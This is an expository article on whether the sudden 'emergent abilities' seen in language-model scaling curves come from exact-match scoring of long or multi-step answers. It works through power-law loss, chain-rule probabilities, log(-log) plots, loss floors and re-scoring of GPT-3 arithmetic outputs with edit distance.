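# How output length and multi-step correctness shape apparent emergence in scaling curves

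## Scaling curves, exact-match scoring and the first reports of sudden abilities

An emergent ability of large language models is a skill that small models seem to lack and a larger model has, with little warning in the scores of the models in between. The best-known example is multi-digit addition. Researchers began collecting examples between 2020 and 2022 and have argued about their cause ever since, because the same models improve quite steadily at predicting ordinary text. One possible cause is that many tests give credit only when the whole answer is right. A long answer has many places to go wrong, so a model may improve at every part of it long before its score rises.

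### Tokens, loss and power laws

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or groups of digits. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, software uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

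Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The loss measures prediction error as the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of that probability. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 for that token, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30.

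A scaling curve plots a loss or a test score against model size, training data or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, in FLOPs). For the loss, Kaplan and colleagues found a power law. With enough data, a model with N parameters had a loss of about

$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}, \quad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 0.95, and increasing them tenfold multiplies it by 0.84. A model with 10 million parameters has a loss of about 3.4, one with 100 million about 2.8, and one with a billion about 2.4. The typical (geometric mean) probability on the correct token rises from roughly 3% to 6% to 9%. The loss falls without any sudden step, and it forms a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Later versions of the law add a floor below which the loss cannot fall, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)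 treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one range of scale to another.

Researchers still dispute why loss falls as a power law rather than along some other curve. The popular suggestion, reviewed in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), is that text already contains power laws and the loss inherits them. Under Zipf's law, for example, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so a language has a few very common words and a great many rare ones. A model would learn the common patterns early, and each further multiplication of scale would let it learn more of the rare ones, reducing the loss by less each time. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) states the assumptions that lead from Zipf's law to neural scaling. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*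 (2026) instead predicts scaling exponents from two measurable quantities: how quickly the next token becomes easier to guess as the context lengthens, and how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. Its predictions agree well with the exponents of small models trained on two datasets. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) proposes a rival mechanism that requires no power law in the data and arises from the softmax function, which turns a model's raw outputs into probabilities.

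The smooth curve is an average over many kinds of text. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compared it to a seasonal average, which is easier to predict than the weather on a given day. Any one task covers a tiny part of what a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely changes.

### Marking an answer right or wrong

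Exact-match scoring also differs from loss in that it gives 1 if the whole answer equals the target and 0 otherwise. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, includes the sample problem 65360 plus 16204, which equals 81564. If a model writes 71564, four of the five digits are right. The first is wrong because the model didn't carry the 1 after adding 5 and 6 in the thousands column, a mistake GPT-3 often made. Under exact match, this answer scores 0, the same as a blank answer.

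The number of digits in an answer can differ from the number of tokens. *Language Model Behavior* (2023) points out that a fixed vocabulary splits large numbers in unpredictable ways, so a five-digit answer may be two or three tokens long for one model and five for another.

The other common metric is the multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the model puts more probability on the correct option than on any other, and 0 otherwise. With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average. If a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 10% to 30% while one wrong option stays at 35%, the grade is still 0. It changes to 1 once the correct option gains a few more points and overtakes the wrong one. This jump doesn't depend on the length of the answer, which may be a single letter.

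The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* illustrates both marks with an athlete in training who jumps a little higher each week. Anyone who records only whether she clears a one-metre hurdle will see failure for a long time and then, rather quickly, success.

### GPT-3's scores, and how a chart shows them

The GPT-3 team trained eight models of different sizes and gave each one 2,000 random problems per arithmetic task, with worked examples in the prompt. They also set five word puzzles of 10,000 words each. Two of the sums and two of the puzzles came out like this, in per cent of exactly correct answers:

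| Parameters | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | Restoring a word with cycled letters | Removing symbols inserted in a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 | 9.3 | 0.3 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.30 | 10.7 | 2.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 | 14.5 | 4.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 | 16.7 | 6.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 | 21.9 | 11.0 |
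| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 27.7 | 27.3 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 | 37.9 | 67.2 |

Ganguli and colleagues chose three-digit addition as their lead example of an abrupt ability. The curve on their chart looks flat and then rises sharply, partly because accuracy is plotted on a linear scale from 0 to 100, where 0.15% and 0.90% both look like zero. The two scores represent 3 and 18 correct answers out of 2,000. On a logarithmic accuracy scale, the small models' scores would form a bumpy upward slope leading to those of the large models.

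The horizontal axis shows model size on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase takes up the same width. A linear scale would squeeze seven of the eight models into the first 8% of the chart. But the logarithmic scale also changes how steep the curve looks. The score rises by about 1.2 points per added billion parameters between 6.7 and 13 billion, and by less than half a point per added billion between 13 and 175 billion, so the famous last segment would be the less steep of the two on a linear scale. The chart also has no data points between 13 and 175 billion parameters. That gap covers more than a third of the logarithmic axis, and the line across it just connects the two endpoints.

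The axes cannot account for everything, though. The puzzle with cycled letters sits on the same two axes and climbs without any hockey stick.

Accuracy in these results also falls as the numbers get longer. The largest model got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80% of three-digit ones, about 25% with four digits and 9 to 10% with five. If the threshold is the scale at which a score first reaches 50%, two-digit addition has a threshold of 13 billion parameters, three-digit addition has one somewhere between 13 and 175 billion, and the longer sums do not reach 50% even in the largest model. But the steps needed to reach an answer can matter more than its length. The same model multiplied two-digit numbers correctly only 29% of the time, although a product such as 4275 is no longer than many three-digit sums. It solved only 21% of problems that chain two one-digit operations, such as (2 ×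 4) × 6, where the answer, 48, has just two digits.

### The 2022 definition

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the standard definition of emergence in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that extrapolating from the smaller models therefore could not have predicted it. On a scaling curve, performance stays near random up to some scale, then rises well above random.

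They collected cases from several model families, many of them from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests. On its arithmetic task, which mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored near zero until 13 billion parameters (2 × 10²² training FLOPs) and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion (10²³ FLOPs). Scores on word unscrambling rose sharply at around the same scales. They list 13 billion parameters as the GPT-3 threshold for three-digit addition and subtraction, and 175 billion for the four- and five-digit versions.

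The definition is loose because it depends on which models were trained and what counts as near random. Two of the co-authors sorted BIG-bench's 210 tasks by hand and acknowledged that the line was partly subjective. Test conditions matter too. The GPT-3 team said performance on its own word puzzles improved smoothly on the whole, while Wei and colleagues listed BIG-bench's unscrambling task as emergent and its "cycled letters" task as flat, with no model above chance. The prompt may account for part of the difference, since the GPT-3 team put 100 examples in each prompt and the BIG-bench curves are based on two-example prompts. In the GPT-3 team's tests, the model's score on cycled letters fell from 38% with 100 examples to 22% with one and under 4% with none.

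The threshold for an ability also varies between models. Wei and colleagues counted 14 tasks on which PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. They suggested that better training data and architectural changes, including a tokenizer that splits numbers into separate digits, might explain the difference.

All these models have since been replaced. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a score of 96.4% on grade-school word problems for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has itself long been superseded, and three-digit sums are no longer a very informative test of leading models. But the curves are still hard to interpret, because a score near zero may mean either that a model is far from acquiring a skill or that it is most of the way there and the metric doesn't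 show it.

### What the authors suspected at the time

The idea that scoring produces part of the jump is as old as the definition. Srivastava and colleagues, who introduced BIG-bench in *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022), rated its tasks for "linearity" and "breakthroughness", which roughly measure how steadily and how suddenly performance improves with scale. According to Berti and colleagues, they also noticed that the jumps disappeared under smoother metrics that give partial credit.

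Wei and colleagues wrote that exact match on a long target may disguise "compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They thought something similar might hold for arithmetic and multi-step reasoning, where the grader looks only at the final answer. They also suggested that a task requiring a certain number of sequential computations may need a network with at least a proportional number of layers. If so, a small model fails because it has too few layers to do the task, rather than because exact match gives no credit for nearly correct answers.

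They did not think that scoring was the whole explanation, and gave two reasons. The first is that a jump in final answers does not explain why the intermediate steps suddenly become better than random. This has force only where somebody has measured the steps and found a jump in them, since steps that improve gradually could still produce a sudden rise in complete answers. The second reason is stronger: many of the emergent tasks are classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get wrong. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, for instance, every model in DeepMind's Gopher family below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, with chance at 25%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. Answer length cannot be the reason for that. A multiple-choice grade has a cut-off of its own, however, so the example counts against length and not against scoring in general. (Their own trials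 with partial-credit metrics still showed jumps, contrary to what the BIG-bench authors had seen.)

Their sorting of the BIG-bench tasks provides little direct support for the multi-step idea. Arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share of emergent tasks, and a large share of the tasks tagged "multi-step" were flat. But this flatness is weak evidence against the idea, because a long task with all-or-nothing scoring should look flat until models are large enough, and the largest model of 2022 may not have been large enough.

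 That leaves the tags compatible with either view.

A jump in scores caused by the scoring method can still matter to people who use the model. *Emergent abilities and grokking* makes this case for reasoning tasks, where one wrong step can make all the later ones wrong. A partly correct answer is of little use to someone who needs the final result. And before any model has solved a task, researchers may not know which simpler parts to measure, so a smooth curve that exists in principle may not help them forecast.

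When GPT-3's score on three-digit sums rises from 8% to 80%, the evidence has to show how much of the rise comes from each of three possible sources. The first is the number of tokens that must all be right at once. The second is other features of the test, such as a cut-off between options, the examples in the prompt or too few problems to tell a low score from zero. The third is a change in the model, for example a way of carrying digits that the larger network has learned and the smaller one has not.

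## Theory: how answer length changes the probability of a fully correct answer

Part of the effect of answer length follows from arithmetic alone, before anyone runs an experiment. Take one question with a single correct answer that is L tokens long, and let software sample an answer from the model's probabilities. The chain rule of probability gives the chance that the whole answer comes out right:

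$$P(\text{all correct}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_L$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability the model gives to the correct first token, $p_2$ is the probability it gives to the correct second token given the correct first token, and so on. The last token should be the marker that ends the answer, because a model that writes 815640 when the answer is 81564 is also wrong.

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so multiplying the probabilities amounts to adding the losses:

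$$P(\text{all correct}) = e^{-L \times \text{mean token loss}}$$

Suppose a model gives the five digits of 81564 the probabilities 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99. Ignoring the end marker, the probability of the whole number is their product, 0.67. The five losses add up to 0.40, their mean is 0.08, and exp(−5 × 0.08) is again 0.67.

The identity is exact even when the tokens depend on one another, as the digits of a sum do, because each probability in the product is conditional on the earlier tokens. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, assumed independence in their well-known version of the argument, although they didn't need to, and conceded in a footnote that the assumption is false. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, get the same formula from the success rate of each step given that the earlier steps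 succeeded.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) describes how one error can lead to others, because a wrong token corrupts the text on which all later predictions depend. Under exact match, however, the first wrong token already makes the answer wrong, so later errors can't lower the score further. The score therefore depends only on the model's loss on each correct token given the correct text before it, which is also what training measures.

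### The shortcut p^L

Most discussions replace the product with $p^L$, which adds the assumption that per-token accuracy $p$ is the same at every position and on every question. This shortcut gives the following shares of fully correct answers.

| Answer length L | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 99.5% | 0.871 |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 98% | 0.966 |
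| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 0.993 |

In the first three columns of scores, each step to the right cuts the error rate per token by a factor of ten. For five-token answers, nearly all the visible gain comes from the first step. For 100-token answers, the first step adds 37 points and the second adds 54, and a model at p = 0.9 appears unable to do the task at all.

Zhao and Ren note that the score on an answer of L tokens rises with per-token accuracy p at a rate of $Lp^{L-1}$. At p = 0.9, this rate is about 3.3 points per percentage point of per-token accuracy for five-token answers and 0.003 for 100-token answers. At p = 0.99, it is 4.8 for five-token answers and 37 for 100-token answers.

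Tokens vary in difficulty. If four tokens of an answer are certain and the fifth has a 50% chance of being correct, the average p is 0.9 and the shortcut $p^L$ predicts 59%, but the true probability is 50%. Within a single answer, using the plain average never underestimates the probability, because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject uniform token error and argue that reliability over long outputs depends on a handful of decision points. Experiments that lengthen a task have since measured how far real models depart from $p^L$. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their own derivation is approximate, since it replaces the average of a quantity with the exponential of its average logarithm. The chain rule gives the result for one question without this substitution, but the problem returns when a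 test averages over many questions.

### Adding model size

To turn this into a scaling curve, the theory needs a rule for how the token loss falls as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues used a power law for illustration. With N for the number of parameters and a for the exponent, the token loss is

$$\ell(N) = (N/c)^{-a}$$

The constant c is the model size at which the loss equals 1, which corresponds to a per-token accuracy of 37%. Putting this loss into the identity gives

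$$\text{accuracy}(N) = e^{-L(N/c)^{-a}}$$

The threshold for any score s follows by setting the accuracy equal to s, taking logarithms and solving for N:

$$N_s = c\left(\frac{L}{\ln(1/s)}\right)^{1/a}$$

Doubling the answer length therefore multiplies the threshold by $2^{1/a}$, whatever the score. This factor is larger when the loss falls more slowly (smaller a). It is 2 when a = 1, 4 when a = 0.5, 16 when a = 0.25 and 1,024 when a = 0.1.

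Take a = 0.5 and c = 1 million parameters (round numbers, not a fit to any real model). The thresholds are then:

| Answer length L | 10% correct | 50% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 million | 2.1 million | 90 million |
| 5 | 4.7 million | 52 million | 2.3 billion |
| 20 | 75 million | 830 million | 36 billion |
| 100 | 1.9 billion | 21 billion | 900 billion |

In every row, the model that gets 90% right is about 480 times as large as the model that gets 10% right, whether the answer is one token long or a hundred.

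### Why long answers look sharper

The constant ratio holds for any exponent. One can absorb L into the constant and write the accuracy as the one-token curve with c replaced by $cL^{1/a}$. On a logarithmic axis, multiplying c by something slides the whole curve to the right and leaves its shape alone. The rise from 10% to 90% always takes

$$\frac{1}{a}\log_{10}\frac{\ln 10}{\ln(1/0.9)} \approx \frac{1.34}{a}$$

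factors of ten in model size. The steepest point is always at 37% correct, where the score climbs by about 85 × a percentage points per factor of ten. On a linear axis the longer answer actually has the gentler curve, since its rise is spread over many more parameters.

This seems to contradict much of the literature. Zhao and Ren describe "sharper apparent thresholds for longer chains". Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, write that a longer sequence "sharpens the transition", but their equation has the same form as the one above and implies only a shift. Schaeffer and colleagues plot curves for target lengths 1 to 5, and only the longer ones look emergent.

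When plotted against per-token accuracy p, the probability of a fully correct answer rises more steeply for longer answers. For a five-token answer, it rises from 10% to 90% between p = 0.63 and p = 0.98. For a 100-token answer, it does so between 0.977 and 0.999, a range 16 times narrower. But both rises require the token loss to fall by a factor of 22, so under a power law they take the same multiple of scale.

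The rest of the impression comes from which part of the curve a chart shows. With the same a and c as in the table, models with 100 million to 100 billion parameters would score as follows.

| Parameters | L = 5 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 61% | 0.005% |
| 1 billion | 85% | 4% |
| 10 billion | 95% | 37% |
| 100 billion | 98% | 73% |

The two columns are parts of the same curve, 400-fold apart in scale, although the right-hand column looks like an emergent ability and the left-hand column like routine progress. The short-answer curve also starts flat, but at scales below the smallest model tested. The long-answer curve rises steadily even in its lower tail, but a test of a few thousand questions would usually give a score of zero there.

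The shared shape is also lopsided. Rising from 0.1% to 10% takes 0.48/a factors of ten in scale, while rising from 90% to 99.9% takes 2.02/a. The curve therefore bends much more sharply at the bottom than at the top, and a chart that shows only the bottom bend will look more abrupt than one that shows only the top.

Longer answers can sharpen the curve if the token loss doesn't follow a power law. Suppose p follows a logistic curve against the logarithm of model size, with steepness k. The rise from 10% to 90% then takes 1.91/k factors of ten in model size for one token, 1.44/k for five, and at least 1.34/k however long the answer is. The effect is real but modest, and most of it appears by the fifth token. If the loss instead fell ever more steeply on a log-log plot, longer answers would keep sharpening the curve without such a limit. Zhao and Ren don't specify in their illustration how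 per-step success changes with scale, so their claim may hold for the curve they chose.

There is a less comfortable consequence for anyone who hopes to explain sudden abilities by length alone. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for the loss on general text was 0.076. With that value the rise from 10% to 90% would take between 17 and 18 factors of ten, and doubling the answer length would multiply the threshold by about 9,000. GPT-3's eight models span only about three factors of ten, and its score on three-digit addition went from 8% to 80% within little more than one. Scoring can account for the long flat stretch and the tight corner at its end. The speed of the rise comes from a, and the token loss on sums must have fallen far faster than the loss on average text. (Fits that subtract a floor from the loss give larger exponents than 0.076, which narrows the gap somewhat.)

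### The log(−log) plot

Taking logarithms twice turns the theory into a straight line, and a straight line is easy to check:

$$\ln(-\ln \text{accuracy}) = \ln L + a\ln c - a\ln N$$

This is a straight line with slope −a when plotted against the logarithm of model size. Answer length affects only the intercept, so answers of 5, 20 and 100 tokens should give three parallel lines, and each doubling of L should raise the line by 0.69. If the lines bend or have different slopes, something other than length is affecting the results.

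*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives the same form from the individual tokens, starting with a separate constant and exponent for each one. The derivation assumes that one correct token sequence is far more probable than any other, that each token's loss can approach zero, and that all the losses fall with the same exponent. The single constant in the exponent is then the sum of the tokens' constants. Tokens that even a small model predicts easily add almost nothing to that sum, so L in the simple formula effectively counts only the tokens a model could plausibly get wrong. A 100-token answer with five difficult tokens therefore behaves much like a five-token answer.

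Researchers also use the transformation without counting tokens. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) fits ln(−ln accuracy) for models whose weights are stored at reduced precision, as a linear function of the logarithm of model size, with additional terms for the number of bits and other settings. The fit excludes configurations with an adjusted accuracy of 0.01 or less for numerical stability. A good linear fit in such a setting supports the functional form but isn't evidence that answer length produced it.

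The plot cannot show a score of exactly 0% or 100%. The size of the sampling error also varies along the vertical axis. For a test of 1,000 questions, it is about 0.07 at 1% correct and about 0.32 at 99% correct, so an apparent bend among the best models may be sampling error.

On this plot, GPT-3's published scores for the puzzle with cycled letters form a nearly straight line, with a slope of about −0.18 between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters and about −0.14 between 6.7 and 175 billion. For three-digit addition, the slopes over the same ranges are −0.08 and −0.94. The smallest model's addition score rests on three correct answers out of 2,000, but no plausible error in that number would straighten the line. Changing the answer length only moves a line up or down, so length cannot have caused the bend.

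The small models may have been partly guessing. A model that gets the leading digits of a sum right and picks the last two at random will score about 1%, and all the models up to 6.7 billion parameters scored less than that. The loss on those last digits may have barely changed over a fifty-fold increase in size and then fallen quickly. That would be a change in what the models had learned, in addition to the effect of exact-match scoring. We can't tell from an average over 2,000 sums which digits improved, so this explanation is speculative.

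### When the loss never reaches zero

The power law used so far lets the token loss shrink towards zero, so every task reaches 100% eventually. If the loss has a floor E, the accuracy picks up a factor that no increase in model size can change:

$$\text{accuracy}(N) = e^{-LE} \times e^{-L(N/c)^{-a}}$$

The first factor caps the probability of a fully correct answer. A floor of 0.01 per token, which corresponds to p = 0.99, limits five-token answers to 95%, 20-token answers to 82%, 100-token answers to 37% and 1,000-token answers to 0.005%. On the log(−log) plot, the line stops falling and levels off at the same model size for every answer length, because changing L still only shifts the line up or down.

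A floor also spoils the neat sideways shift. The threshold formula becomes

$$N_s = c\left(\frac{L}{\ln(1/s) - LE}\right)^{1/a}$$

and has no solution once LE reaches ln(1/s). With E = 0.01, no model of the family gets half its answers right beyond 69 tokens, which puts a ceiling on its horizon length (the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%). Just below that limit the cost explodes. For 60-token answers and a = 0.5, the floor multiplies the size needed for 50% by about 55.

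Majumdar proves a related bound. If each step has at least an ε probability of a fatal error, the chance that an answer of length L is acceptable is at most exp(−εL), whatever the model's architecture. With ε = 0.01 and L = 100, the bound is again 37%.

Whether a task has such a floor depends on how far the question determines the answer. Majumdar identifies the floor with the uncertainty about the output that remains once the input is known, and classifies tasks on that basis. In arithmetic and formal proof, the input fully determines the answer, so the floor is zero in principle. A factual question may lack necessary information, and supplying it, for instance by retrieving a document, lowers the floor. In creative writing, some of the uncertainty is permanent because what counts as correct depends on the reader. The floor that researchers fit to the loss on web text comes mostly from the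 many ways a sentence can continue, so it should not be applied to five-digit sums.

Researchers can also estimate a floor directly from task scores. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) does this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It models the negative logarithm of the pass rate as a constant plus one power law in parameters and another in training tokens. The constant is the negative logarithm of the accuracy cap. In tests that predicted the highest-compute model from lower-compute ones, the fitted values stabilized only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute, so a cap inferred from small models alone is unreliable.

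### Questions of unequal difficulty

A benchmark score is an average over questions, and the average of $p^L$ differs from the average p raised to the power L. Suppose answers are 20 tokens long, and the per-token accuracy p is 0.99 on half the questions and 0.81 on the other half. The model then answers 82% of the easy half and 1.5% of the hard half correctly, for a score of 42%. Raising the average p, 0.90, to the 20th power gives 12%.

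Averaging over questions of unequal difficulty makes the shortcut's estimate too low, whereas averaging over tokens of unequal difficulty within a single answer makes it too high. A researcher who knows only the average per-token accuracy on a test cannot tell which error is larger.

The relative gap grows with length. At 100 tokens the same mixture scores 18%, while the average p predicts 0.003%. Inferring per-token accuracy from the scores at each length would give 0.917 for five-token answers, 0.957 for 20-token answers and 0.983 for 100-token answers. Tokens would seem easier in longer answers, although their difficulty has not changed. The estimate rises because the hard questions contribute almost nothing to the score when answers are long.

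Using the average p also causes an error when a model gets repeated attempts, but in the opposite direction. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$, which is concave in p, so putting in the average p gives too high a result. In Zhao and Ren's example, the model always fails half the questions and always solves the other half. Two attempts still solve only half of them, but putting the average p of 0.5 into the formula gives three quarters. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) addresses this problem when forecasting success over many attempts from the loss. It uses a Beta distribution to model how success probabilities vary across questions, and it models how that distribution changes with model size and training data. An accurate theory of answer length would need the same information.

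Mixed difficulty also changes the scaling curve. Suppose both halves of a test have 20-token answers and a = 0.5, but the hard half needs models 1,000 times larger for the same score. The average score then takes nearly five factors of ten in model size to rise from 10% to 90%, compared with 2.7 for either half alone, and it levels off around 50% on the way. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that mixing can also make a rise look more sudden. If scores on the easy questions stall or decline while scores on the hard ones improve, the total can look flat and then jump, even though neither group's scores do.

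Mixing questions that share the same exponent a can flatten the line on the log(−log) plot but can never make it steeper than a. A few easy sums among many hard ones could therefore explain why GPT-3's line for three-digit addition was so flat at first. They could explain the later slope of 0.94 only if the loss on the hard sums was itself falling that fast.

### Several valid answers, and greedy decoding

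The chain rule gives the probability of one sequence of tokens. When a grader accepts several sequences, the accuracy is the sum of their probabilities, and the probability of the reference answer is only a lower bound. This bound can be very loose for programming tasks. Suppose a correct program involves ten choices between two equally good variable names, and the model picks each name half the time. It writes the reference program once in 1,024 attempts on average, but it may pass the tests every time. Each of those choices adds 0.69 nats to the loss on the reference, even though either name is correct.

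Majumdar defines correctness over groups of equivalent outputs, so that a paraphrase or a renamed variable doesn't count as an error. Word problems with worked solutions also have many acceptable outputs, because different lines of reasoning can lead to the same final number. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* relates the pass rate on GSM8K to the likelihood of the reference solution. If that solution were the only acceptable one and the model had a single attempt, the two would be equal. The fitted relation instead needs a constant, a multiplier and an exponent. It still leaves less scatter than a fit on compute, so the reference likelihood helps predict the pass rate even when the two aren't equal.

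Exact match against a single reference also makes the ranking of models noisy when several answers are legitimate. Majumdar shows that this noise comes from the task. If two runs of a benchmark draw different references, the models' scores in the two runs cannot correlate perfectly.

The identity also assumes that software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Many tests instead use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. It always picks a correct token with a probability of 0.40 if the two alternatives have 0.30 each, but never picks one with 0.45 if an alternative has 0.50. The greedy answer to any one question is therefore either always right or always wrong. As the probability of the correct token rises smoothly, the score on that question can jump, as in multiple choice, even if the answer is only one token long. The average score over a whole test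 still rises smoothly if different questions jump at different scales. If many jump at about the same scale, the average rises more steeply than one would expect from the loss.

Yue and colleagues adapted the theory to this case by replacing the probability of the correct token with the share of positions at which the correct token ranks first. They measured this share for 24 models from four families, averaging over at least 500,000 tokens for each data point. Its negative logarithm also falls as a power law in model size. On encyclopedia articles, legal documents, web pages and code, the exponents ranged from about 0.05 to 0.13, close to those for the loss on the same text.

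For a run of L tokens, Yue and colleagues raised the share to the power L and got the same curve as before, with the negative logarithm of the success rate multiplied by L. This step assumes that errors at different positions are independent, because the share is an average over positions and the chain rule doesn't justify raising an average to a power. If difficult tokens cluster together, as they do in real text, runs will be error-free more often than the formula predicts. Even so, they report that fitted power laws follow the measured success rates closely for several run lengths.

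Their exponents, 0.05 to 0.13, are as small as Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for the loss. At those values, model size would have to grow by 10 to 27 orders of magnitude for the probability of a fully correct answer to rise from 10% to 90%. On ordinary text, then, ranking tokens instead of weighing their probabilities does not make a long answer emerge any faster.

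## Re-scoring the same model outputs with different metrics

If exact match hides gradual improvement, scoring the same answers with partial credit should reveal it. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic by keeping each model's outputs fixed and changing only the scoring, so any difference between the resulting curves comes from the metric.

### One set of sums, two scores

The experiments used the four GPT-3 and InstructGPT models publicly available from OpenAI in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. InstructGPT is GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. Each prompt contained two worked examples and a new problem, which was either to multiply two two-digit numbers or to add two four-digit numbers. The models answered at temperature 1, which samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and at temperature 0, which is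 greedy decoding. The charts have a separate curve for each target length from one to five.

One score was accuracy, meaning exact match. The other was token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the target. If the target is 81564 and each digit is one token, 71564 and 8156 are each one edit away, and a blank answer is five edits away.

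Token edit distance grows roughly linearly with errors because each wrong token usually adds one to it, however many other tokens are wrong. If ε is the error rate per token, an answer of L tokens has an expected distance of about

$$\text{token edit distance} \approx L\varepsilon$$

This holds even if errors are not independent, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means. The main text of Schaeffer and colleagues' paper gives the correct formula, but the appendix gives the expected distance as L(1 − ε), which is the expected number of correct tokens. For five tokens and an error rate of 1%, the expected distance is 0.05, whereas the appendix formula gives 4.95.

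The relation is approximate for two reasons. First, a model that writes 1564 instead of 81564 has every digit in the wrong place, but one insertion repairs the answer. Second, ε includes tokens written after a mistake, while the per-token accuracy p in the chain rule applies only when the answer so far is correct.

Accuracy on four- and five-digit targets stayed low and then rose sharply with model size, as in the published cases of emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues report that token edit distance improved smoothly as models grew on both tasks. As they had predicted, accuracy fell roughly geometrically with target length, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to it. When tested on more problems, even the small models had above-chance accuracy.

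The curves for short targets may reflect easier problems as well as shorter targets. A product of two two-digit numbers has at least three digits, and a sum of two four-digit numbers has at least four, so a one-digit target must come from smaller numbers or from part of an answer.

### What the change of score does to the curve

The figures below illustrate what the power-law theory predicts for such a comparison. They assume five-token answers, an exponent a of 0.5 and a constant c of 1 billion parameters, and are not measured results.

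| Parameters | Per-token accuracy | Exact match | Mean number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 18% | 0.02% | 4.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 42% | 1.2% | 2.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 68% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 175 billion | 93% | 69% | 0.4 |

From each model to the next, exact match rises by about 1, 13 and 54 points, while the number of wrong tokens falls by 1.2, 1.3 and 1.2. The drops in wrong tokens are so even partly because of the choice of models. The last model is 26 times as large as the one before it, while the earlier steps increase model size by factors of about four and five.

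In this theory, switching from exact match to edit distance shifts the curve, here to models 25 times smaller, without making it gentler, because the share of correct tokens is the same as exact match on a one-token answer. The flat start now lies mostly below 350 million parameters, where the test has no models.

That is enough to answer the practical complaint that small models show no sign of progress. It also means that whether the edit distance curve looks smooth depends on where the tested models fall on it. On a much harder task, the same four models could fall on the flat part of both curves.

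### The search through BIG-bench

Two arithmetic tasks are a small sample, so Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at which metrics produced the jumps reported on BIG-bench. They borrowed a formula from the benchmark's creators. For models in order of size with scores $y_1, y_2, \dots$, it is

$$\text{emergence score} = \frac{\pm(\max y - \min y)}{\sqrt{\text{median}\left((y_i - y_{i-1})^2\right)}}$$

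The sign is positive if the best model is larger than the worst. The formula divides the total improvement by the typical change in score between neighbouring models, so a curve that is flat nearly everywhere and rises once gets a high value.

Applied to the GPT-3 results for all eight models, the formula gives about 321 for three-digit addition, 33 for two-digit addition, 28 for removing inserted symbols and 7 for unscrambling words with cycled letters. Eight models that improved by equal steps would get exactly 7. The ranking seems sensible, but the value for three-digit addition is so high because the denominator, the typical step between models, is only 0.25 points, or five sums out of 2,000. If most of the small models had scored zero, the denominator would have been zero. Exact match on long answers produces tiny steps among small models, so the formula partly measures how strongly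 a metric compresses low scores.

The cut-off is also debatable. According to Berti and colleagues, the analysis counted a curve as emergent only if it scored above 100, but they think values from 20 to 100 might also qualify. With a cut-off of 20, three of the four GPT-3 tasks above would count instead of one. Their own example of a jump, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, gets 8.5, which is below both cut-offs. A family of four models can hardly reach a high value unless two of the three score changes between successive models are very small.

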